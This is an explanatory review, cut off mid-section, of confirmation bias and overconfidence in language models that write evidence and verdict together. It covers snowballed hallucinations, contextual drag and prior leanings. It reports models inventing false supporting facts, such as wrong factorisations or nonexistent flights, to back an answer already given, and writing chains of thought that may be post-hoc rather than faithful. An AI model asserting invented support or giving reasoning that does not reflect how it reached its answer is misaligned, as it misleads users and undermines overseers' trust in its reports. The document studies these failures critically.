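# Confirmation bias and overconfidence when a language model writes its evidence and its verdict in one stream

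## How a model can appear to support a conclusion it already favours

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People use these models to answer questions, check claims, grade essays, forecast events and review code. In most of these jobs, they want both evidence (facts, quotations, test results, steps of reasoning) and a verdict (an answer, label, grade or probability). The model usually writes both in a single continuous output, where each part can influence everything after it. This is called one-stream generation.

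A model may favour a conclusion before it writes any of the evidence for it, in which case it might have written the same supporting sentences whether or not the conclusion was true. This makes it hard to know how much the evidence is worth, though readers will normally take those sentences as reasons for the conclusion. Psychologists have studied the same problem in people for decades, under two names. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, produce, interpret or weigh evidence in favour of a conclusion already held or suggested. Overconfidence is certainty higher than the rate at which one is right.

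### Writing one word at a time

Before a model can process text, software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model then assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and a sampling procedure picks one. As *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the loop, the chosen token becomes part of the context (all the text the model can see when it writes the next word), and the model goes on to the token after that. *Discrete Diffusion Models for Language Generation* (2025) spells out the arithmetic for a three-word sentence:

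P("The cat sleeps") = P("The") · P("cat" | "The") · P("sleeps" | "The cat")

The bar means "given". Each factor depends on everything to its left and on nothing to its right.

So by the time a model is halfway through a long answer, its context holds the user's question and a good deal of its own prose. The procedure treats both as material to continue from. (There is a qualification: *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports that models trained to act as assistants predict their own text with less uncertainty than other models' text.)

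The model also cannot go back and revise what it has written. *Engineering of Hallucination in Generative AI* (2026) compares this to dictation, citing Paul's first letter to the Corinthians, in which Paul says whom he baptised and then has to add a household he had left out. A model can likewise add "that was wrong", but the wrong words stay in the context.

*Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining* (2026) points out that generated text lacks a further constraint found in text that people write and revise, where each word has to fit a continuation that does not change to suit it. A model writes the continuation afterwards and adapts it to whatever came before. A mistaken early claim can therefore appear in a perfectly smooth paragraph, and the smoothness is only weak evidence that the claim is right.

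### Two orders for evidence and verdict

Call the question Q, the evidence E and the verdict V. Probability theory offers two ways to break up the chance that a model writes a particular pair of evidence and verdict:

Evidence first: P(E, V | Q) = P(E | Q) · P(V | Q, E)

Verdict first: P(E, V | Q) = P(V | Q) · P(E | Q, V)

In the evidence-first order, the model writes evidence given only the question, then a verdict given both the question and the evidence. In the verdict-first order, it writes a verdict given only the question, then the sort of evidence that tends to follow such a verdict.

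A model asked whether 2100 is a leap year can open with "Yes" and naturally continue "because 2100 is divisible by 4." That is true but doesn't settle the question, since a century year must also be divisible by 400. A model that works through the divisions first finds that 2100 isn't divisible by 400 before it gives a verdict. A model that answers first can still do the same division, but too late to change the "Yes", so it must either contradict itself or find some way around the result. Models sometimes get around it by stating something false, which is called a snowballed error.

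The two lines are algebraically equal, and for a single fixed joint distribution the order would not matter. But asking a language model for the answer first and asking it for the reasons first are different prompts, and they can lead to different distributions over evidence and verdicts. In the verdict-first line, P(V | Q) is the probability of a verdict when the model answers quickly. In the evidence-first order, the overall probability of that verdict is an average of P(V | Q, E) over all the evidence the model might have written, and it may be quite different.

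Whether the verdict comes before the evidence depends on the whole stream, including any part the user does not see. Many current systems are reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought (intermediate reasoning) before the answer, so a visible reply that opens with "No" may follow a thousand words of reasoning.

Putting the evidence first does not make it neutral, however. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, write the evidence-first line with one more term, B, for what the model already favours. With R for the reasoning and A for the answer, it reads:

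P(A, R | Q, B) = P(A | Q, R, B) · P(R | Q, B)

A model's existing preference for a conclusion can affect both which reasons it writes and how it interprets them. The model may therefore be arguing for a verdict from the first sentence, even if it writes three paragraphs before stating one.

### New information and restated leaning

Not all the text a model writes before its verdict is suspect, because some of it adds something the quick answer lacked. A retrieved document supplies facts from outside the model, and a test result depends on how the tested program actually behaves. A completed calculation also adds something, even though its answer already followed from the question, because the model had not yet worked it out.

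Other text only reflects the answer the model favoured before it wrote any reasoning. Phrases such as "it is widely accepted that" and "the most natural reading is" can do this, as can many sentences that are more specific.

A useful test is whether the model would have written something different if the conclusion were false. Correct working for 2100 divided by 400 passes this test because it shows whether the result is a whole number. A sentence that the model would have written either way is no evidence for the claim. Other cases fall in between. If a model searches only for documents that support a claim, it may well find one even if the claim is false, so the document is weaker evidence than it appears. Facts recalled from training are perhaps the hardest to judge. A recalled fact may be relevant information that the quick answer had failed to use, or the model may have selected it,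 because of its leaning, over ten others that pointed the opposite way.

### How 60% becomes 93%

The likelihood ratio is the standard measure of the strength of evidence. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 means that the evidence favours neither the claim nor its negation. To update a probability, one converts it into odds, multiplies by the ratio and converts the result back.

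Suppose a model assigns a 60% probability to the claim that a certain bridge opened before 1930. It then writes two supporting sentences, one saying that the bridge's style fits the 1920s and the other that most accounts place the opening in that decade. It wrote both only because it already leaned towards the claim. It looked nothing up, and would have written the same sentences had the bridge opened in 1935. If the model then treats each sentence as independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3, the probability rises from 60% to about 93%.

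- The starting odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5 to 1.
- After one sentence they are 4.5 to 1, which is 82%.
- After both sentences they are 13.5 to 1, which is 93%.

The correct ratio for each sentence is 1, so the justified figure is still 60%. The model has counted its own leaning three times, once as the starting point and once in each of the two sentences.

Calling the two sentences "independent" is a separate mistake. If both had paraphrased a single real document with a likelihood ratio of 3, the justified figure would be 82%, because paraphrasing a document adds no evidence.

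*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega et al., 2021) offers a plausible mechanism for why a model would give weight to its own sentences, though its subject is models that choose actions, not models that write arguments. It describes a delusion in which an agent treats its own actions as evidence about the task. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, retells its example of a game in which the player has to open the box that holds a prize and avoid a frog. Suppose a model learns the game from records of players who knew where the prize was. In those records, the box a player opens nearly always has the prize in it. The model has no information about where the prize is, so it picks a box more or less at random. If it then conditions on its own choice as it would on a recorded player's, it will predict that the prize is probably in that box.

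Written argument seems to have the same structure. When a person writes that most accounts place the opening in the 1920s, the sentence is some evidence about the bridge, because people tend to write such things after reading accounts. A model trained on human text can learn that connection. When the model writes the sentence because it already favours that date, the connection is gone, but the wording is the same. Ortega and colleagues propose treating self-generated actions as interventions, so that the agent learns from what it observes after opening the box but not from having chosen it. They add that the delusion arises only where a hidden factor influences both the action and the outcome, so it needn't affect every task.

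The 60% example is also idealised. It assumes that the starting figure already reflected everything relevant the model knew, which often won't be true. If writing about the bridge brings up a relevant fact that the quick answer missed, some increase in confidence is justified. Only measurement can show how much real models count their own sentences twice.

### Confirmation bias and its forms

In *Confirmation Bias*, a review of research on people, Nickerson (1998) describes the bias as seeking or interpreting evidence in ways partial to existing beliefs, expectations or a hypothesis in hand. He stresses that it is unwitting, unlike the one-sided case a barrister builds on purpose. He also argues that people favour the hypothesis in front of them even when they have no personal stake in it. This makes the concept easier to apply to language models, because it doesn't require the model to want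 its answer to be right.

Joshua Klayman's 1995 review emphasises the outcome. In *Hypothesis Testing and Evaluation*, McKenzie draws on Klayman and Nickerson for a working definition of confirmation bias as testing or evaluating a hypothesis in a way that systematically produces too much confidence in it. On this definition, a lopsided procedure is a bias only if it leaves people too confident.

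The bias can enter at four points:

- Production. People recall or think up reasons for the side they favour, and few for the other side, although some can supply the opposing reasons when somebody asks for them.
- Search. People look where they expect to find support. Somebody who suspects that a hidden category is "small red circles", when it is really "small circles", and who tests only small red circles will get a "yes" every time and never discover the error.
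- Interpretation. People read ambiguous evidence in the favoured direction. A friend who does not return a smile from across the room didn't see you, and a person you think of as cold has snubbed you.
- Updating. People give supporting evidence more weight than opposing evidence, or ask only how well an observation fits the favoured hypothesis and never how well it fits the alternative. The latter amounts to using the top half of the likelihood ratio without the bottom half.

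Some of this behaviour is reasonable. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, argued that much apparent bias in how people search for evidence is better understood as a general strategy of testing cases where they expect a "yes". McKenzie explains that this strategy often works well outside the laboratory. If an advertiser believes that television advertising sells a product, but only prime-time television does, the advertiser can find this out by trying television. Prior beliefs may also reasonably affect how people interpret evidence. For example, someone who hears that the Earth is cone-shaped should doubt the report before doubting that the Earth is round.

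McKenzie's main point, which he takes from Klayman, is that one-sided search does no lasting harm if one corrects for it afterwards. The harm comes when search and evaluation are both flawed. In his example, half the creatures on an imaginary planet are Gloms and half are Fizos, and 10% of Gloms and 50% of Fizos wear hula hoops. Somebody who suspects that a creature is a Glom asks whether it wears one. "No" should raise confidence in Glom from 50% to 64%, and "yes" should cut it to 17%. "No" is the more common answer (70% of creatures give it) but the weaker evidence, so average confidence over many creatures stays at 50%. If the questioner instead treats the answers as equally strong, so that "yes" cuts confidence only to 36%, the average rises to about 56%, even though the creatures and the questions are the same.

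Discounting evidence properly requires knowing how it came about. In one-stream generation, a sentence the model copied from a document and one it wrote because it already favoured a conclusion may look alike in the context by the time it reaches its verdict. Long conversations might make this worse. In *Confirmation Bias in Generative AI Chatbots*, a conceptual article without experiments, Du (2025) argues that when a user's question presupposes its answer, the chatbot's later replies rely increasingly on text it has already generated, which compounds the assumption.

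### Belief, overconfidence and calibration

The word "belief" is shorthand when applied to a model, and researchers use it for different measurable things. Wan and colleagues use the probabilities a model gives to each answer option when it has to answer without reasoning. They measure the strength of the belief by entropy, scaled from 0 (all the probability on one option) to 1 (an even spread). A 60 to 40 split on a yes-or-no question scores about 0.97, which is a very weak leaning. In *Martingale Score*, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) measure the belief expressed in the output. A separate judge model, meaning a language model that grades text, reads the reasoning and gives each step a belief score between 0 and 1. He and colleagues say they use the word loosely and take no position on whether models hold beliefs as people do. The worked example above does not depend on that question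 either.

Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. Researchers measure it by grouping many answers by stated confidence and counting how many in each group are right. Nickerson describes the plot of these results, called a calibration curve. On a perfect curve, accuracy matches confidence at every level, so 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are correct. Overconfidence appears as accuracy below the stated confidence. If the model in the bridge example handled a hundred such claims in the same way, it would state 93% confidence in each and be right about 60 times, a gap of 33 percentage points.

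The Brier score condenses performance into one number. For each claim, take the stated probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the claim turned out true and 0 if not, then average the squared differences over all n claims:

Brier score = (1/n) · Σ (p − o)²

Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. On a set of claims of which 60% are true, saying 60% each time scores 0.24. Saying 93% each time scores about 0.35, so the two empty sentences have given the model a worse score than it would have got by answering 50% every time. The score also rewards telling true claims from false ones, which calibration alone does not. A forecaster who says 60% every time is perfectly calibrated on that set but does not separate the true claims from the false ones.

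Measurements of overconfidence depend on which questions are asked and on how confidence is defined. Some of the overconfidence reported in people may be an artefact of question sets with too many items on which the usual clues mislead, an argument that Nickerson finds forceful. For a model, "confidence" can mean the number it writes down, the probability it gives to the words of its answer, or a judge model's assessment of its tone, and these can differ. A high answer probability after a long chain of thought may reflect commitment to the reasoning already written rather than reduced uncertainty, as *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) argues for models that take images as well as text.

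### Four ways to separate evidence from verdict

If the problem is that evidence and verdict influence each other, an obvious response is to separate them. There are four main ways to do this, and each removes a different part of the influence. The bridge example can illustrate all four.

Separation by order keeps a single context and puts the evidence before the verdict. The user asks the model to state what it knows about the bridge's construction and opening, and only then to say whether it opened before 1930. This adds only a little text. The verdict is not yet in the context when the model writes the evidence, but the model's prior leaning still affects both factors in Wan and colleagues' equation.

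Separation by context means producing or checking the evidence in a fresh context that does not contain the draft verdict. For example, if the model has drafted "the bridge opened before 1930", a new session receives only the question "In what year did the bridge open?", and a program or a person compares the reply with the draft. The draft cannot influence the reply, but the same model is answering, so if it learned the wrong year in training, it may well give the wrong year again.

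With separation by model, one model collects passages about the bridge and a different model reads them and gives the verdict, so the deciding model's own leaning does not affect which passages are collected. How much independence this gives presumably depends on how different the two models are, since models trained on much the same text can share mistakes. The deciding model also sees only the passages that the collecting model passes on.

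In separation by rule, a fixed procedure outside the model decides the verdict. The model labels each source as supporting the claim, contradicting it or neither. A short program then returns "supported" if at least two sources support the claim and none contradicts it, and "undecided" otherwise. The model cannot bias this last step directly, and anyone can inspect the rule. But if the model labels a vague passage as support because it already favoured an early date, the program will still count that passage.

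## When the answer comes before the explanation

In the leap-year example, a model that has already written "Yes" may state something false when its arithmetic contradicts that answer. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) tested whether real models do this in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. (A "hallucination" is a false statement that a model presents as fact.) In spring 2023, they tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. These models are long out of date, but neither wrote hidden reasoning before its reply, so the first word on the screen was also the first word in the stream. This makes the experiment easier to interpret than most later ones.

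### Three sets of questions

Zhang and colleagues wrote three sets of 500 yes/no questions:

- Primes: whether a given number is prime, for 500 primes between 1,000 and 20,000. The correct answer is always "yes".
- Senators: whether any US senator both represented a given state and attended a given college. The correct answer is always "no".
- Flights: whether one can get from one city to another, given a list of 12 one-way flights among 14 cities. The correct answer is always "no".

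Because all the questions in a set have the same correct answer, every wrong answer needs a particular kind of false support, which researchers can check by looking it up or calculating. For example, the wrong answer that a prime number isn't prime needs false factors, and the wrong answer that a route exists needs a flight that isn't on the list.

The models nearly always gave their answer first. The first token was "Yes" or "No" in 95.67% of GPT-4's replies and 98.40% of ChatGPT's. ChatGPT answered 39.87% of the questions correctly, while GPT-4, generally considered the better model, answered only 16.6% correctly.

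### Why the first word is unreliable

A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, passes its input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. A model that answers with its first word therefore has only one pass to solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues cite a theoretical result by William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal that a transformer with limited numerical precision can solve only problems in the class TC⁰ in one pass. Roughly, these are problems that split into many small parts that a machine can work on at the same time. Finding a flight route doesn't look like such a problem, because the flights worth considering next depend on where the last one landed. Testing whether a number is prime probably isn't one either.

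The argument rests on conjectures that most specialists believe but nobody has proved, and it applies only to inputs above some size. The paper doesn't establish that numbers below 20,000 or maps with 12 flights are large enough. The argument also doesn't cover the senator questions, which are hard because they require searching memory.

It also doesn't explain why GPT-4 was wrong five times out of six, when random guessing would have been right half the time. When answering immediately, the models evidently leaned towards "no" on the primes and, for GPT-4 at least, towards "yes" on the other two sets. Only about one in nine whole numbers between 1,000 and 20,000 is prime, so "no" is a sensible guess for a number in that range, but it is always wrong on a set that contains only primes. The accuracy figures are therefore a poor guide to how often these models would go wrong on an ordinary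 mix of questions. What the models wrote after a wrong first word is the more important result.

### 13 × 745

When the researchers asked GPT-4 whether 9677 is prime, it answered no and gave the factorisation 13 × 745, which is actually 9685. The last digits alone show the mistake, since 3 × 5 ends in 5 and 9677 ends in 7. In a new session without the first answer, GPT-4 answered that 13 is not a factor of 9677.

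A prime has no factors except itself and 1, so any other factors GPT-4 gave after answering "no" had to be false. Zhang and colleagues saw it withdraw a wrong answer in only a limited number of cases.

One of the flight answers is perhaps more worrying. Asked for a way from city F to city I, GPT-4 gave a route of five flights: F to H, H to K, K to G, G to B and B to I. Four of these are on the list, so somebody who checks only one flight will probably find nothing wrong. The flight from K to G isn't on the list, and the route depends on it because no real flights connect the two parts of the map it joins. In a new session, with the same list in view, GPT-4 said that there was no flight from K to G.

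For every wrong answer, the researchers extracted the false supporting claim, presented it to the same model in a new session, and counted the claim as a snowballed error if the model rejected it.

| Set | Model | Wrong answers out of 500 | Own false claims rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primes | ChatGPT | 339 | 125 (36.9%) |
| Primes | GPT-4 | 374 | 346 (92.5%) |
| Senators | ChatGPT | 153 | 98 (64.1%) |
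| Senators | GPT-4 | 435 | 323 (74.3%) |
| Flights | ChatGPT | 410 | 396 (96.6%) |
| Flights | GPT-4 | 442 | 417 (94.3%) |

Averaged over the three sets, the published shares are 67.37% for ChatGPT and 87.03% for GPT-4. The paper reports 68.6% for ChatGPT on the senators, but 98 out of 153 is 64.1%, so ChatGPT's average should be about 66%. The averages hide a large difference on the primes. ChatGPT accepted most of its own false factors even when it saw them alone, so many of those errors may just be poor arithmetic.

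### Could a habit of saying "no" explain this?

When a model later rejects its own false claim, Zhang and colleagues infer that it could have avoided making it. But a model that answers "no" to almost any question about numbers would deny both that 9677 is prime and that 13 is a factor of it. The experiment would then record a snowballed error, even though the model had worked out neither answer.

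This explanation is a serious possibility for the primes, because the error and the correct reply to the check are both "no". In the conference version of their paper, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2024) report a March 2024 rerun with an updated GPT-4. The model said that 494 of the 500 primes were not prime, then rejected its own factors in 478 of those cases. That looks a lot like answering "no" regardless of the question, so the prime results alone are weak evidence.

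The same habit can't explain the errors on the senator and flight questions, where the wrong answer is "yes" and the correct reply to the check is "no". A model that always said "no" would have answered the original questions correctly, and one that always said "yes" would have accepted its own false claims in the checks. Across the two sets, GPT-4 answered "yes" falsely and then "no" in the check 740 times. It didn't reject everything in the checks, either. For example, it had named John P. Hale as a New Hampshire senator who attended the University of Pennsylvania. In the new session, it confirmed that he had represented New Hampshire but denied that he had attended the university.

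The models could still produce this pattern through a more complicated habit of answering "yes" when asked whether something exists and "no" when asked about a specific case. To rule this out, we would want to know how often they reject true claims of the same kind, such as a claim about a flight that is on the list. Zhang and colleagues don't report this.

The Hale case also shows that some of the checks were imprecise. GPT-4 originally answered that Hale graduated from Bowdoin College and later attended Pennsylvania's law school, so its later statement that his alma mater was Bowdoin doesn't clearly contradict its first answer. The flights provide the clearest evidence, because the model has the full list in its context both times and a flight is either on it or not. GPT-4 rejected 94% of the flight claims it had relied on.

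### Asking for the steps first

Zhang and colleagues also tried adding "Let's think step by step" to each question, which encourages the model to write its working before its verdict. This was an early test of separating the two by order. GPT-4's errors fell from 1,251 to 58 out of 1,500, and ChatGPT's fell from 902 to 141. With the added prompt, neither model made any mistakes on the senator questions.

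Writing the steps first made GPT-4's errors much rarer, and the number of snowballed errors fell from 1,086 to 55. Those 55 were still about 95% of its 58 remaining errors, so once GPT-4 had gone wrong, it was no better at recovering.

One of ChatGPT's flight answers shows how an error can snowball inside the working, because a model can become committed to an intermediate claim as well as to a verdict. ChatGPT wrote that there were three options from city E, when there were only two. It then invented a flight to city C to complete the list of three, and based its next step on that flight. In a new session, it rejected the invented flight.

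It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the order itself. With the step-by-step prompt, the model also does more computation before it reaches the verdict, because it makes another pass for each token of working. The effects of order and extra computation are very hard to separate for routes and primes, because the model has to have done the steps by the time it answers. The improvement might be smaller on questions that need little calculation but are difficult because the model already leans strongly towards one answer. The next section covers these questions.

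The prompt also didn't work everywhere. The conference version adds Llama-2-70B-chat, an open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download) from the company Meta. Its error rate was about 67% with the prompt and about 67% without it. Zhang and colleagues then made the questions harder by combining three in one, for instance by asking whether any of three numbers is not prime. Even with the step-by-step prompt, GPT-4 got 56.87% of these wrong, and it rejected 78% of the resulting false claims when asked separately. When the researchers read the answers, they found that the models were often committing to a verdict first again. An instruction to think step by step evidently doesn't guarantee that the evidence will come first. (The exact figures for the combined primes need some caution. One of the supposed primes in the paper's sample question is 2171, which is 13 × 167.)

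Changing how the model picks words did little to reduce errors. More random sampling barely changed error rates. Beam search keeps several candidate continuations at once, so it could in principle have dropped the ones that began badly. The researchers could test it only on Llama, where it reduced errors on the questions about primes, increased them on the questions about senators and left the average unchanged.

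### Errors with nothing to defend

In these experiments, the false statement supports a verdict. Later work found that a model's earlier mistakes make new ones more likely even when there is no verdict to support. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, a model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Most of the models were almost perfectly accurate on the first turn.

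Accuracy fell over many turns, possibly just because the conversation got longer. To test this, the researchers rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier totals was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They marked a turn as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong.

Accuracy at turn 100 fell steadily as the share of wrong totals in the history rose. Increasing model size reduced the loss of accuracy from length but not the loss from errors. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2, two of the largest open-weight models of the time, were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a history without mistakes, but their accuracy still fell as the researchers added mistakes. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this follows from training a model to produce likely continuations, since the likely continuation of a record full of errors contains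 more errors.

If that is right, a model's own text can mislead it in at least two ways. It can create pressure to make a particular statement come out true, as with 13 × 745, and it can more generally make the model likely to continue in the same manner. The second effect would matter even for a model that never argued for anything.

In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) tested the more capable GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They placed a wrong answer in the conversation, either as the model's own earlier reply or as the user's suggestion, and left it uncorrected. The models often repeated the wrong answer, and performance fell by 38% in mathematics and 40% in coding. In tests on small open-weight models of 2 to 4 billion parameters, the drop grew by more than 14% as the number of repeated mistakes rose from one to five.

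The mistakes didn't need to be tempting. When a model always solved a problem, the researchers had no natural error to use, so they inserted a random whole number between 0 and 100. The size of the coding result probably depends on the choice of problems, since each model was tested on 50 it had failed on its first attempt. A model may well be harder to mislead on problems it can solve easily.

### What reasoning models change

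Sinha and colleagues found one clear exception. When they switched on thinking mode in the Qwen3 models, accuracy at turn 100 stayed level even when every earlier total was wrong. Ordinary chain-of-thought prompting didn't have this effect. They offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for getting the task right, which may weaken its tendency to write whatever is likely to come next. The chat software also deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, and the new reasoning they inspected didn't refer back to earlier answers.

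Reasoning models do worse when they have to engage with the mistaken text. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models hard problems along with one or two incorrect solutions, and told them to verify each solution before writing their own. Most open-weight models lost 10 to 20 percentage points on competition mathematics. On problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a single wrong draft cut Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 65% to 41% and GPT-OSS-20B's from 52% to under 18%. The best commercial models were much steadier. Gemini 3 Pro stayed at 98.75% on those problems and GPT-5 fell by less than a point, though it lost about six points on the 2025 examination. Each of these comparisons covers no more than 13 problems, which each model attempted 16 times.

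The drafts came from three strong open-weight models, so the model was usually reading another model's mistake and had no answer of its own to defend. Telling it that the draft was wrong didn't remove the loss in accuracy. Even when a model had itself labelled the draft incorrect, it didn't always recover. Nvidia's Nemotron models largely did, but GPT-OSS-20B remained far below its normal accuracy.

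Cheng and colleagues also used a puzzle in which the player makes 24 from four numbers. Any solution can be drawn as a tree of operations, so a program can measure how similar two solutions are. After seeing a wrong draft, models wrote solutions closer to it in structure than those they wrote without it. The draft still influenced their choice of operations even when the instructions labelled it as wrong.

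The two papers' results for the Qwen3 models seem to conflict, but a difference between the tasks could explain this. In the adding task, a reasoning model could ignore its old answers and apparently did. Cheng and colleagues told the models to work through the mistaken text. So reasoning may protect a model mainly by letting it start afresh, and protect it less when the error is part of what it has to reason about. Neither paper tests this directly, and the tasks differ in other ways too.

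### Replacing the first error

In *From Architecture to Output*, Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026) tested whether correcting a model's first error would remove the later ones, which Zhang and colleagues had not done. They took 111 answers to obscure factual questions in which a model had stated a wrong fact and then built on it. They replaced the wrong fact with the correct one and let the model continue. The share of answers with further errors fell from 92.5% to 48.1%.

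The control weakens this apparent support for snowballing, because the truth of the inserted fact made no detectable difference. Replacing the wrong fact with a different wrong fact left 61% of continuations free of further errors, compared with 55% for the correct fact, a difference well within chance. Part of the improvement may also come from selection. The researchers chose answers in which the model had already built on a mistake, so a fresh continuation from almost any starting point would tend to look better.

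Sadi and colleagues also asked each question again in a new session, and the models answered correctly in only 2 of 111 cases. They conclude that the first error came from missing knowledge rather than from suppressing a correct answer, which seems right for these questions. Zhang and colleagues used a slightly different test, though. GPT-4 couldn't determine whether 9677 was prime either, but it rejected the supporting claim about 13. Sadi and colleagues didn't ask their models about the supporting claims one by one. Their result still limits how widely the 2023 finding applies, since a model can reject false support only on subjects where it has enough knowledge to recognise it.

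The later errors make an answer harder to repair as it grows, whatever their cause. *The Hallucination Snowball* studies pipelines in which several models work in sequence, each using the previous one's output. With a check between stages, 16.2% of false claims remained at the end. With a single check on the finished product, using the same tools, 58.4% remained, only 2.3 percentage points fewer than with no check.

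## When reasoning comes first but an answer is already favoured

In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 made far fewer errors when asked for the steps first, but those questions could be worked out step by step. A question such as "Where would someone most likely keep a spare key?" needs common sense and hardly any calculation, and a model may strongly favour one option before it has written any reasoning. Wan and colleagues studied what reasoning does in such cases by testing three open-weight models, Mistral-7B, Llama3-8B and OLMo2-7B, on multiple-choice questions ranging from everyday common sense to algebra.

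### Measuring the prior leaning

The researchers took a model's leaning from the probabilities it gave the options when it had to answer without reasoning. An option can be several tokens long, so they averaged the log probabilities of its tokens and rescaled the results to add up to 1 across the options. They then calculated the entropy, where n is the number of options:

H = −(1 / log n) · Σ P(Aᵢ | Q) · log P(Aᵢ | Q)

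Dividing the entropy by log n, where n is the number of options, lets us compare a question that has two options with one that has five. If a model puts 90% on one of five options and 2.5% on each of the others, the normalised entropy is about 0.29, which indicates a strong leaning. If it puts 40% on one and 15% on each of the others, the normalised entropy is about 0.93.

Entropy doesn't show whether the favoured option is right, so Wan and colleagues subtracted the log probability of the correct option from that of the best-scoring wrong one. A large positive value means that the model is confidently wrong.

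### Writing the rationale and using it

The researchers wanted to study how a model writes a rationale (the reasons it gives for an answer) separately from how it uses that rationale to choose. To do this, they needed to know which answer each rationale supported, whatever the model finally chose. Four larger models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, read the question and the rationale and voted on which answer the rationale supported.

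The main analysis covers Mistral on CommonsenseQA, a set of 1,221 everyday questions with five options each. When Mistral strongly favoured an answer before reasoning, its rationales were shorter, focused more on the answer they supported, and gave fewer reasons for rejecting the others. They were also more likely to support the answer it already favoured. When Mistral was confidently wrong, most of the errors arose while it was writing the rationale. It followed the rationale about as well as usual, but the rationale supported the wrong answer.

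For the second stage, the researchers measured how much a rationale raised the log probability of the answer it supported. When the model's leaning was weak, the increase depended heavily on the rationale's content, such as its relevance and whether it stated a conclusion outright. The content mattered less when the leaning was strong, and Wan and colleagues infer that the model was relying on its leaning instead.

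This second result may partly be a ceiling effect. If a model already gives an answer 95% probability, even an excellent rationale can add only five percentage points, so good and bad rationales will look much the same. The pattern was also less clear in OLMo2. Testing whether a model resists a rationale requires rationales that contradict the answer it favours, and a model with a strong leaning rarely writes these itself.

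### Exchanging rationales

Wan and colleagues avoided this problem by giving each model rationales written by another model. They selected questions where the rationale supported a different answer from the one the receiving model favoured and contained enough information to answer without seeing the question. They then counted how often the receiving model switched to the answer the rationale supported.

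| Questions | Writer | Reader | Strong leaning | Medium | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | Mistral | OLMo2 | 50.0% | 63.6% | 77.6% |
| CommonsenseQA | OLMo2 | Mistral | 51.0% | 71.8% | 83.3% |
| SocialIQA | Mistral | OLMo2 | 41.7% | 42.5% | 56.5% |
| SocialIQA | OLMo2 | Mistral | 38.0% | 56.7% | 69.8% |

On SocialIQA, a set of questions about social situations, the reader followed the contrary rationale less often when its own leaning was stronger, in all four pairings. Even with a weak leaning, it did not follow the rationale in between about one-sixth and four-ninths of cases.

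This is the paper's most direct evidence that a leaning affects how a model uses reasons, because the model that read the rationale didn't write it. It is also relevant to having one model write the evidence and another decide, because the deciding model's own leaning still affects how it uses that evidence.

### When keeping the first answer is reasonable

A model that switches answers less often when its initial leaning is strong isn't necessarily biased, because a model that weighed evidence perfectly would do the same. Suppose a question has two options and two models give a contrary rationale the same weight, a likelihood ratio of 5 against their favoured answer. A model that starts with 60% confidence in that answer falls to 23% and switches, while one that starts at 95% falls to 79% and keeps it.

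Whether the refusals were mistakes depends on calibration. If answers given with 95% confidence are right 95% of the time, a model should usually keep them after reading one short argument against them from a model of similar ability. The exchange experiment scored agreement with the rationale, not with the correct answer, so some refusals were probably right.

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) make a more general case for this strategy in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*. A model with limited computation wastes some of it by working out again what it already has good grounds to believe. If it makes a mistake partway through its reasoning, it may do better to return to a confident first answer than to follow the mistake to its conclusion, but this does harm when the first answer is wrong.

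The findings about how rationales are written are correlational, and question difficulty could explain some of them. When a question is easy, the model leans strongly towards one answer and needs only a short explanation. Wan and colleagues averaged results across questions with similar entropy before calculating most of their correlations, which removes noise but generally makes a correlation look stronger than it is across individual questions.

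StrategyQA contains yes/no questions that require a model to recall several facts and combine them. A second version, StrategyQA+F, supplies those facts with the question, so the model can't recall only the convenient ones. This should weaken the influence of any answer the model already favours.

| Model | StrategyQA: direct, then with reasoning | Gain | StrategyQA+F: direct, then with reasoning | Gain |
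|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 59.4%, 62.9% | 3.5 | 73.4%, 80.8% | 7.4 |
| Llama3-8B | 64.2%, 66.8% | 2.6 | 76.0%, 81.7% | 5.7 |
| OLMo2-7B | 57.2%, 60.7% | 3.5 | 71.2%, 73.8% | 2.6 |

The gain from reasoning roughly doubled for Mistral and Llama and shrank slightly for OLMo2. This supports the theory only weakly. Each version has only 229 questions, so the rise in Mistral's gain amounts to about nine answers. Supplying facts also gives a model more material to reason with, which could increase the gain even if the model had no bias.

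Wan and colleagues also ranked the question sets by expected vulnerability to confirmation bias, from CommonsenseQA (most vulnerable) to algebra (least), and they report that Mistral's gains from reasoning strictly follow the ranking. Their results don't quite match this, since Mistral gained 0.2 points on SocialIQA but lost 0.8 on PIQA, which they rank as less vulnerable than SocialIQA. And OLMo2 gained 14.3 points on CommonsenseQA, despite its ranking. They attribute this gain to OLMo2's weaker leanings, which is plausible, but they offer the explanation after the fact.

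The three models have only 7 to 8 billion parameters, and each wrote one short rationale without going back over it. Current reasoning models are often far larger and can abandon a line of argument halfway through.

### Do the written reasons decide the answer?

Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects what led the model to its answer. If the model already favours an answer, its chain of thought may be unfaithful, because the model could be writing reasons for an answer it would have given anyway.

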